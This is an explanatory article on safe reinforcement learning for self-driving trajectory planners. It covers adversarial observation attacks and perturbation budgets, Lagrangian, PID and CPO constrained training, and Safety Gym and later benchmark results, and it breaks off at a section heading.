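# Training trajectory planners to stay safe under adversarial inputs, and the limits of that training

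## What is a learned trajectory planner, and how can its inputs be attacked?

A trajectory planner is the part of a self-driving car or mobile robot that chooses the path and speed to follow next. Perception software first turns camera images, radar returns and laser scans into a description of the surroundings, and a forecasting module estimates where other road users are going. The planner uses this information to pick a course, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers have mostly written planners by hand, but a learned planner uses a neural network trained on recorded driving or in simulation.

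A small change in a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can produce a large change in its output. A planner's output moves a vehicle, so the result may be a collision. The cause can be a falsified sensor reading or another driver who behaves dangerously. Researchers try to remove this weakness by training planners under attack and by putting explicit limits on unsafe behaviour, and they test the results mainly in simulators. The protection a planner gains depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do, which differs a good deal between studies.

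### From observation to trajectory

*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2023) presents a learned planner for simulated highway driving. At each step, a sampling routine proposes about 10,000 trajectories that the car could physically drive. Each trajectory is a list of positions on the road, one per time step up to a fixed horizon. The network scores each trajectory by estimating the reward that would follow, and the car takes the one with the highest score. It drives only the first segment before the planner repeats the process with new observations. Many learned driving systems instead output a single acceleration per time step along a fixed route. This still determines where the car will be and when, and much of the work on attacks uses these simpler systems.

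The network can learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Such data are plentiful, but the training is open-loop, meaning that the network's outputs never alter the recording. Once the car drives by itself, a small error takes it to positions that the human drivers never reached and the network was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch distribution shift. Reinforcement learning avoids it by training in closed loop. The network drives in a simulator, receives a numerical reward based on what happens next, and adjusts its weights to increase that reward. Training then includes the consequences of the network's own mistakes, including dangerous situations that nobody could ethically stage on a public road. However, training a single model this way can take several weeks.

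Planners also differ in their inputs. The Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the manual page for the driving simulator highway-env, describes a table with one row for each nearby vehicle, giving its position and velocity, and a stack of recent greyscale images of the scene. A planner that takes the table depends on perception software to find the vehicles. An end-to-end planner takes the images directly and uses one network to turn pixels into actions. The planner of Zhang and colleagues falls in between, since its input is an overhead picture that software draws from a road map and the past positions of the surrounding vehicles. The format matters to an attacker because a table may hold only a few dozen numbers, each with a physical meaning, while a stack of images holds tens of thousands, most of which could shift slightly without anyone noticing.

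### Policy, reward, cost and the safety limit

The policy, written π, is the function that maps an observation to an action. In a learned planner, this function is the neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Reward is a number that the policy receives at each step for doing the task, and cost is a count of unsafe events.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a reward function. A simulated car must turn left across traffic that does not stop for it, in an episode of at most 30 steps. The reward at each step is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 metres per second, minus 1 if the car collides. A crash therefore cancels the reward for one step at maximum speed, and the car also loses whatever reward it would have received afterwards. By choosing this formula, the designer has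 set how much extra speed makes up for a crash, perhaps without meaning to.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use, the problem is to find the policy that solves

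$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

Here t is the time step, and r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value in the left-turn study, an event 30 steps ahead has about 74 per cent of its full weight. 𝔼 is the average over many runs under policy π, with varying starting positions and traffic. The threshold κ is the largest average cost the designer will accept.

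If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, then, ignoring discounting, the average cost is the probability of a crash. A limit of κ = 0.01 therefore permits an average of one crash per hundred runs. Because the constraint applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it and still crash on a particular run. Training commonly enforces the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty on cost.

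Researchers can also test a finished planner in open or closed loop. An open-loop test feeds it a recorded drive and measures how far its outputs are from what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what it observes next. The choice of test matters more under attack. Fan and colleagues point out that a slight change in acceleration may do no harm at first, but a planned sequence of such changes can compound until the car hits something. An open-loop test would record each change as a minor deviation and miss the collision.

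### What an attacker can change

These attacks began in 2017, when Huang, Papernot and colleagues altered the screen images that trained policies received while playing four Atari video games (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*). In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. According to the review in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), later researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attackers, and a 2024 method links its changes from one time step to the next.

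An observation attack falsifies the policy's input without changing the world around it. For example, the planner's input might put the car ahead at 22 metres when it is actually 20 metres away. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute which change to each input number would most disturb the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the trained network's weights. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker knew the training environment, the algorithm and the network's design, trained a separate copy, and computed the changes on that copy. In another version, the attacker did not know the algorithm. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but even the least informed attacker lowered the score significantly in most games.

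The attacker must also be able to alter data on its way into the planner. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can read a driving policy's observations and actions but can alter only the observations. They class the attack as black-box, but both of their methods for computing the changes use a network's gradients, so an attacker without access to the network would need a substitute. Overwriting the action directly would cause a crash more reliably, but they consider it unrealistic in most practical settings because it requires higher privileges in the car's software.

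Even the assumption that an attacker can overwrite the planner's observations is a strong one for a car on the road. Liu and colleagues give a broader reason to study false observations: sensor noise and mistakes in perception software also make what the planner observes differ from the actual scene. A policy that withstands the worst possible error of a given size also withstands ordinary errors of that size. A policy that withstands only ordinary errors may still fail under the worst one, because ordinary errors seldom fall in the worst direction.

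Other road users can attack a planner without any access to the car. In a simulated example from *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an oncoming car switches on its turn signal and then drives straight on. The planner predicts that the oncoming car will turn off and starts its own left turn, and the two cars collide even though every sensor reading is correct. Such an attacker must be able to put a vehicle in the right place and know, or find out by trial, which manoeuvres the planner handles badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gives an idea of how much trial that takes. It trained opponents against finished policies in simulated robot contests, and the opponents won reliably after less than 3 per cent of the training steps that the victims had needed. They won by moving in ways that produced physically genuine observations that the victim's network could not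 handle, rather than by playing well. Scenario generators automate the search for such movements in traffic.

An attacker can also alter the physical scene. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road surface might confuse a lane-following policy, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists stickers on road signs among the threats to driving systems. The attacker needs access to the place and enough knowledge of the vision network, or of a similar one, to design a pattern that keeps working as the car approaches and the light changes. Fan and colleagues (2025) study digital attacks partly because they judge physical ones costly to deploy and sensitive to the environment. A planner that receives a list of objects doesn't process the sticker itself, but its input contains any errors the sticker causes in perception. If perception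 misses a car completely, the car is absent from the list, which is a far bigger change than most observation attacks allow.

Finally, an attacker may change how the vehicle responds to commands. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Pan and colleagues in which a trained attacker adjusted the friction and bumps of a simulated road until the driving policy lost stability. Observations and commands are both correct here, but braking no longer has its usual effect. Such an attacker can learn from repeated trials in a simulator. To attack a real car this way, it would need to control the road surface, the tyres or the brakes. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) proposed computing disturbances of the dynamics with the gradient methods that others had used to falsify observations, which again requires access to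 a trained network.

### The perturbation budget

An observation attack would be trivial without a limit on the changes, because the attacker could delete all traffic from the input. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation.

The planner of Wei and colleagues takes a list of 26 numbers as input. Two are the car's own speed and heading. The other 24 describe six neighbouring cars within 200 metres: the nearest in front, behind, front left, rear left, front right and rear right. Each neighbour has four numbers, for relative distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to the true list s, so the planner receives s + δ. All 26 numbers can be changed at once, each by at most ε in either direction. Wei and colleagues use values of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 for ε.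 They also let the attacker interfere in at most 5 of the 30 steps of an episode, arguing that the danger in a turn is concentrated in a few moments.

To find δ, the attacker first picks a target acceleration, such as hard forward acceleration when the car should brake. It then computes how the planner's output changes with each of the 26 inputs and moves every input by ε/50 in the direction that brings the output closer to the target. It repeats this 50 times and clips any entry of δ that exceeds ε in magnitude. This is a white-box attack because it uses the planner's own gradients.

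A budget can also limit the sum of the changes instead of each change. Huang and colleagues set that total at ε times the number of inputs. With 26 inputs and ε = 0.05, the total is 1.3, so an attacker who used it on a single input could move a neighbour's distance across its whole scale, from 0 to 1. In the game Pong, the same rule let the attacker draw a false ball on the screen. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore change the inputs in very different ways, depending on whether the budget limits each change or their sum.

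Values such as 0.05 have no unit because the budget applies to normalised inputs. Designers usually divide each of a planner's inputs by a fixed range so that distances, speeds and angles have similar sizes. Multiplying the budget by that range converts it back to physical units. An example on the Farama Foundation page divides positions by 100 metres and speeds by 20 metres per second. With those ranges, the budgets convert as follows.

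| Budget ε | Change in a position | Change in a speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.03 | 3 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.05 | 5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.07 | 7 m | 1.4 m/s |

Another simulator may scale differently. If a designer divided distances by a sensing range of 200 metres, 0.05 would amount to 10 metres.

Whether such a change is small depends on the road. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), which concerns the forecasting module, sets its limit on the attack in metres. A car 1.7 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.9 metres on either side, and the paper allows no displacement greater than that, so that the falsified car stays in its lane. Five metres sideways would put it in the next lane or beyond. Five metres along the road is a third of a second of travel at 15 metres per second, which can decide whether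 a gap in oncoming traffic is wide enough. Success rates from two studies at the same ε are comparable only if both scale their inputs in the same way.

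## How does training with safety constraints work, and what did Safety Gym show?

The simplest way to make a learned planner avoid danger is to subtract a fixed penalty, λ, from its reward for every unsafe event. The left-turn study, for example, subtracted 1 for a collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises reward minus λ times the number of unsafe events, but the designer has to choose λ, which is hard.

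In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried several penalties for unsafe behaviour on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was smaller than the circle, so the behaviour with the highest reward was unsafe. With a penalty of 1, the robot pursued the reward and heavily violated the safety constraint. With a penalty of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have to retrain the robot to test each value in between.

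Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. A designer who knows how much danger is acceptable cannot calculate the matching penalty before training. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not ensure that earlier policies are safe during training. The right penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct penalty 10 times larger.

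In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer instead sets the limit κ on average cost, for example 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The training algorithm has to find a penalty that keeps the policy within that limit.

### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate the branch of safe reinforcement learning that works without a learned model of the environment. They turn the constrained problem into

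$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big),$$

where J_R is the policy's average total reward and J_C its average total cost. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ can make the whole expression as low as one likes. If the policy stays under the limit, the bracket is negative, the minimising λ is 0, and only the reward remains. The highest value therefore belongs to the policy that earns the most reward among those that respect the limit.

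Training approaches this solution by repeating a loop. The policy drives for a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and cost of every step. It adds up the cost of each episode and takes the average. It then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with a good balance of reward minus λ times cost become more likely. To judge an action, the program uses two further networks, called critics, which estimate the future reward and the future cost from each situation. Finally, it updates the multiplier:

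$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - \kappa)\big).$$

The learning rate α sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Some programs update the multiplier before the policy, but the order makes little difference over thousands of rounds.

Here are three rounds with invented numbers. The limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, α is 0.02, and λ starts at 0.5.

| Round | Average cost | λ in the policy update | Change in λ | New λ |
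|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.02 × (60 − 25) = +0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.2 | 0.02 × (40 − 25) = +0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.02 × (15 − 25) = −0.2 | 1.3 |

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 extra unit of reward and adds one unsafe step. In round 1, the shortcut's net reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the update makes the policy more likely to take it. The net reward falls to −0.2 in round 2 and −0.5 in round 3, and the policy learns to avoid the shortcut. A second shortcut, which earns 1.4 for one unsafe step, has a net reward of −0.1 in round 3 but 0.1 in round 4, when λ has dropped to 1.3. The policy may then return to the second shortcut, which would increase the number of unsafe steps.

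The cost fell between rounds 1 and 2, but the multiplier rose because the cost, at 40, was still above the limit of 25. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. By then the penalty is so heavy that it drives the cost well below the limit, and the policy earns less reward than it could have while staying within the limit. The multiplier then slowly declines until the policy becomes unsafe again. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

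Adjusting α doesn't solve the problem. Proofs that the method reaches a safe policy have assumed that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In the experiments, a very large α removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between its extremes from one round to the next and the robots earned less reward.

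### The PID multiplier

The plain update responds only to the sum of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control and know it for its tendency to oscillate. The usual remedy in industrial controllers is to add a proportional and a derivative term, hence the abbreviation PID. Stooke and colleagues applied the same remedy to the multiplier:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

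Here Δ is the current excess, J_C − κ. I is the running sum of the excesses, which the program keeps at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three weights K. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula behaves like the plain method.

With K_I = 0.02, K_P = 0.02, K_D = 0 and a running sum that starts at 25, λ again starts at 0.5. For the same three costs as above, it then becomes 1.9, 1.8 and 1.1, compared with 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 under the plain method. The penalty now peaks right after the cost of 60 and starts to ease while the cost is coming down. A derivative term would act even earlier. If the cost rose from 15 to 22 in round 4, a K_D of 0.05 would add 0.35 to the multiplier even though the cost was still below the limit of 25.

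In the experiments, the proportional term damped oscillations in a walking robot's cost under four different cost limits. On another task with the same robot, training with this term reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain method did not reach at any learning rate tried. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Cost estimates from a batch of episodes are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms before using them.

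### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier can also lag behind when the policy suddenly acquires a new skill. Achiam and colleagues saw this with their four-legged robot, which under a learned multiplier stayed roughly within its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. The correct penalty then rose faster than the multiplier, and the cost increased sharply.

Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. It solves a small optimisation problem at each update:

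$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - \kappa) + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta .$$

Δθ is the change in the network's weights. The list g gives the estimated effect of changing each weight on reward, and b gives the estimated effect on cost. The first condition keeps the predicted cost after the update within the limit. The second keeps the update small. H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the probabilities of the policy's actions, and δ limits the total change in those probabilities. The permitted area around the current policy is called the trust region because the estimates are reliable only near that policy.

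If the average cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the update must be predicted to lower the cost by at least 5. Among the updates that do, CPO picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward. It then checks that update against the recorded episodes and shrinks it if the estimated cost is still too high. If no update inside the trust region can lower the cost by 5, CPO ignores reward for that round and takes the update that reduces the cost.

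Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far a single exact update can break the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This ε, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget, is the largest difference, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and a δ of 0.01, the second term comes to about 1,400 times ε. If each step can cost at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is of no use once ε passes about 0.07. The program also solves the problem only approximately. To allow for this, Achiam and colleagues trained another model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added its prediction to the cost as a safety margin. In their tests, CPO then held the cost close to the limit throughout training.

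### What a limit on average cost allows

All three methods constrain the average across episodes. Suppose a robot has a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A policy that is safe in 39 out of 40 episodes but spends the whole of the other one in contact with an obstacle averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode, so it meets the limit.

Real training runs show a milder version of this. *Saute RL* (2022) reports both average costs and quantiles for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 16.65 per episode, but the worst tenth of its episodes had costs of 51 or more. The PID version had a lower average cost, 13.72, but the worst hundredth of its episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the plain version.

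A designer can limit the bad episodes directly. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount. A designer can also limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. For the policy that fails in every fortieth episode, the worst 5 per cent of 200 episodes are 10 episodes, 5 with a cost of 1,000 and 5 with a cost of zero. The CVaR at 5 per cent is therefore 500, twenty times the ordinary average. *TRC* (2023) builds such a limit into a trust-region update similar to CPO's. In the car test, adding a CVaR limit to the Lagrangian method reduced the average cost to 1.02, though the worst hundredth of episodes still had costs of 39 or more. The method in *Saute RL*, which gives the policy its remaining cost allowance as an extra input, had an average cost of 0.22 and a 99 per cent quantile of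 zero, with a similar task score.

Limits on tail risk need a lot of data. If the designer cares about the worst 1 per cent of episodes, only one episode in a batch of 100 is relevant. If a crash happens once in 100,000 trips, a batch of that size will almost always contain no crashes, and the estimated tail risk will be zero.

A per-state limit is stricter because it requires the expected cost to stay under the threshold in every state the policy may meet, so safe episodes can no longer make up for dangerous ones. The Lagrangian method then needs a separate multiplier for each state, and since a driving task has too many states to list, a neural network has to estimate the multipliers. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, a multiplier of zero means that the car is safe in that state, and a finite positive value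 means that it is on the boundary. An infinite value means that no action can satisfy the limit any more, for example because the car is already sliding towards a wall. In practice, any value above a set cutoff is treated as infinite.

According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard multiplier update makes these networks oscillate severely, and fixes designed for a single multiplier are inadequate. The paper adds a quadratic penalty on violations, which takes effect while the multipliers are still adjusting, and reports better safety and reward than earlier methods.

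None of these limits blocks an individual action when the policy chooses it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking Lagrangian training for a safety filter, a separate check that can override the policy at run time.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym through OpenAI in November 2019. It is a set of simulated arenas in which a robot has to complete a task without touching or entering things it should avoid. Before then, each group had tested its constrained algorithm on its own tasks with its own measures, so nobody could tell which algorithm worked best.

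Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. There are three tasks: in Goal the robot moves to a marked spot, in Button it presses the highlighted one of several buttons, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot. Each time the robot succeeds, a new target appears, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

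The obstacles include hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no constraints, level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments. The robot detects objects with a simulated laser scanner, which gives separate readings for each kind of object. The program randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a route.

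Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so brushing against a vase counts the same as hitting a pillar at full speed. Ray and colleagues proposed three metrics: the average total reward of an episode (the average return), the average total cost of an episode, and the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The cost rate matters for robots that learn in the real world, where accidents during training do damage too. However, they acknowledge that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

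The Safety Gym experiments tested two standard algorithms without constraints, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), both of which restrict how much the policy can change in one update. They also tested a version of each with a Lagrange multiplier, as well as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an extension of TRPO. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment.

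To average over such different tasks, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. The violation is the cost in excess of 25, again relative to PPO's excess. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
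| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

If PPO's policy had a cost of 100, it would exceed the limit of 25 by 75. A violation of 0.593 would then mean a cost of about 69, and a violation of 0.026 a cost of about 27. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two thirds to three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but regularly exceeded the limit.

The averages combine very different results for different robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return at a violation of 0.014, a reasonable tradeoff. With Doggo it earned only 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Both satisfied the constraint almost completely, but a robot that hasn't learned to walk will seldom run into a hazard. Doggo learned to walk well in unconstrained training, so the difficulty was in learning to walk while satisfying the constraint. CPO taught Doggo to move, earning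 a return of 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignored the constraint.

CPO's poor performance contradicted the results in the paper that introduced it. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors, which they thought did more harm here because the environments were harder than the earlier ones. They did not test this separately, but such errors could enter in several places. CPO assumes that cost changes linearly with the policy update, which is accurate only for very small steps. It also estimates the new policy's cost from the situations that the old policy encountered. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this estimate matches the true cost and its slope at the current policy, but may not match them further away. For example, a robot that turns a little earlier may run into hazards that appear in none of the recorded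 episodes. CPO's final check on the step relies on the same recorded data. Ray and colleagues also left out the learned safety margin that the original version of CPO used.

The two kinds of algorithm handle repeated errors differently, which may also matter. If the cost stays at 40 round after round, a Lagrange multiplier keeps growing. CPO computes its penalty afresh at each update, so if its predictions are too optimistic every time, no correction builds up.

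These results are dated, since they describe five algorithms as OpenAI had implemented and hand-tuned them in 2019. Ray and colleagues cautioned that this tuning did not show the best each algorithm could do.

### What later benchmarks found

Some of the gap between the algorithms came from the software. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on a maintained physics engine, added robots and tasks, and published their own versions of 16 algorithms. On a simple car task, their version of CPO had a cost of 1.63 times the limit, compared with 2.49 times for OpenAI's. Their version also had a lower cost on three other navigation tasks, but it earned less reward on all four.

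Even so, none of the methods reliably stayed within the limit. By a count of the published costs for 20 navigation tasks with random layouts, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on 14, the PID version on 9, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on 8 each. Constraints worked much better in tasks where a robot only has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In those tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98 per cent compared with PPO, but it also reduced the reward by 45 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of the navigation tasks, and a planner in traffic faces at least as much variety.

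Ji and colleagues found that training with the PID multiplier produced fewer strongly unsafe episodes than training with the plain one, but met the limit on fewer tasks at the end. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also gives the spread of the costs after 10 million training steps, again with a limit of 25. These are four of its results for a car that drives to goals past a moderate number of hazards:

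| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 33.41 ± 2.89 | 58.06 ± 42.06 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.27 ± 9.26 | 21.72 ± 32.06 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.04 ± 1.82 | 26.80 ± 5.64 |
| CPO | 25.52 ± 2.65 | 43.32 ± 14.35 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the only one of the four with an average cost under the limit, but its spread is larger than its average. TRPO-Lagrangian is slightly over the limit but far more consistent, and it earns four fifths of PPO's reward. On the task of pressing buttons among moving gremlins, all three constrained algorithms went over the limit and earned almost no reward. The library also includes a method that ends an episode as soon as the robot reaches the limit, and its cost on that task is 25.00 with no spread. A car in the middle of a junction cannot enforce a limit this way, because it cannot end the episode.

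A limit of 25 unsafe steps is loose for a vehicle that carries passengers. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set the limit to zero for a range of simulated robots, including drones and arms, and built every algorithm on TRPO so that only the safety component differed. Neither the Lagrangian methods nor CPO could reliably reach zero cost. The Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but lost a lot of reward on robots with many joints, while CPO kept its reward but was less safe, much as in the 2019 Safety Gym results. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) also set the Safety Gym limit to zero, and its Lagrangian baselines failed to earn a reasonable reward because their training became unstable. The multiplier's update formula may partly explain this. Cost is never negative, so with κ = 0 the difference J_C − κ is never negative either,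 and the multiplier can rise but never fall. A few early accidents can therefore leave a heavy penalty in place for the rest of training.

Zhao and colleagues also compared a multiplier network, which adjusts the penalty to the situation, with a single multiplier. The network gave more stable performance and higher rewards across robots, but it also led to more unsafe behavior, especially for a swimming robot and a four-legged one.

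Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID multipliers still oscillate and depend heavily on their settings. They replace PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unknown disturbances and compensates for them. In the best cases, this cut safety violations by 74 per cent and average cost by 67 per cent.

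In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if a program computes the best multiplier for the current policy directly instead of updating it gradually. The part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ, λ(κ − J_C), is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero if the cost is under the limit and at the largest allowed value if the cost is over. With a limit of 25, a rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would switch the penalty from nothing to the maximum. Yu and colleagues add a quadratic term to make the response gradual. They also calculate a second average cost that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, add it to the ordinary average, and compare the sum with the limit. If high-reward episodes have about the same cost as the rest, the penalty starts when the average cost reaches about half the limit.

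They tested the method on HASARD, a benchmark in which the policy receives first-person camera images. In 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty, it earned a higher average reward than the human baseline and kept its average cost within the limit. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's. Constrained policies have improved greatly since the Doggo results of 2019, although this success is still measured by average cost.

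Researchers have also applied these methods to driving. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a PID multiplier to control the training of a policy for emergency manoeuvres. The cost measures how safe the car's motion is, so the policy can learn to avoid danger before a collision occurs. Safety Gym's tasks also remain in use. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims at hard constraints, used Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and speed-limit tasks in its experiments.

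### What Safety Gym does not test

Safety Gym does not simulate road traffic. Its arena is an open floor without lanes, signals or right-of-way rules, and no other drivers react to the robot. A robot that touches an obstacle incurs a cost of 1 and keeps going, whereas hitting another vehicle usually ends a car's trip. A low cost in Safety Gym is evidence that an algorithm can trade off reward against a separate safety measure, but it doesn't estimate how often a planner would crash on a road.

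Safety Gym also has no fixed split between training and test layouts. Each episode has a new arrangement of objects, so a policy must generalise to some extent, but the same random process generates the arrangements in both training and evaluation. Ray and colleagues noted that users could create a split themselves. Without one, a good score is weak evidence of how a policy would behave among more or faster obstacles than it met in training.

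Finally, Safety Gym has no attacker. Its gremlins move, but their movement isn't aimed at causing collisions. GUARD, by Zhao and colleagues, adds "ghosts", hazards that slowly follow the robot. When eight ghosts replaced eight fixed hazards, the cost of unconstrained TRPO rose for every robot. Most constrained algorithms kept their reward, and their cost fell relative to TRPO's. Because TRPO's own cost had risen, this doesn't show that theirs fell in absolute terms. The ghosts also follow a fixed rule that doesn't take the policy's weaknesses into account, and the robot's sensors always report the ghosts' true positions, which an observation attack would distort.

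## Does a planner trained with constraints stay safe when its observations are falsified?

A policy that stays within its safety cost limit when its observations are accurate can far exceed that limit when an attacker changes those observations slightly. Liu and colleagues showed this on simulated robots whose policies took few or no unsafe steps when not under attack. In one task, their attacks raised the average cost from 0.16 to about 184 in 200-step episodes and also increased the robot's reward.

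### Tempting policies

A constraint makes a difference only if a policy can earn more reward by breaking it. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that meets the cost limit. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit, since no policy that meets the limit can earn more than the best one that does. If a task has no tempting policies, the designer can drop the constraint and use ordinary reinforcement learning.

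In a task with tempting policies, the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and one policy has an average cost of 3 and a reward of 500, while a tempting policy has a cost of 23 and a reward of 600. The robot could choose between them at random before each episode, following the tempting policy 10% of the time. Its average cost would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5, which meets the limit, and its average reward would be 510. The first policy is therefore not the best one permitted, and the same argument rules out any other policy whose cost is below the limit.

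The proof assumes that the policy can store the outcome of the draw until the episode ends, which a network without memory cannot do. Liu and colleagues argue that most tasks don't need the draw, because ordinary policies already cover the range of costs on either side of the limit.

Training doesn't find the exact optimum. With a cost limit of 5, the policies in the experiments had average costs between 0 and 4.6. But a low cost doesn't imply a wide safety margin. If the cost counts steps above a speed limit, a car that always drives just below the speed limit has a cost of zero. Rewarding speed pushes the policy towards driving just below the speed limit, where a small error is enough to make nearly every step unsafe.

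### Attacks that maximise cost or reward

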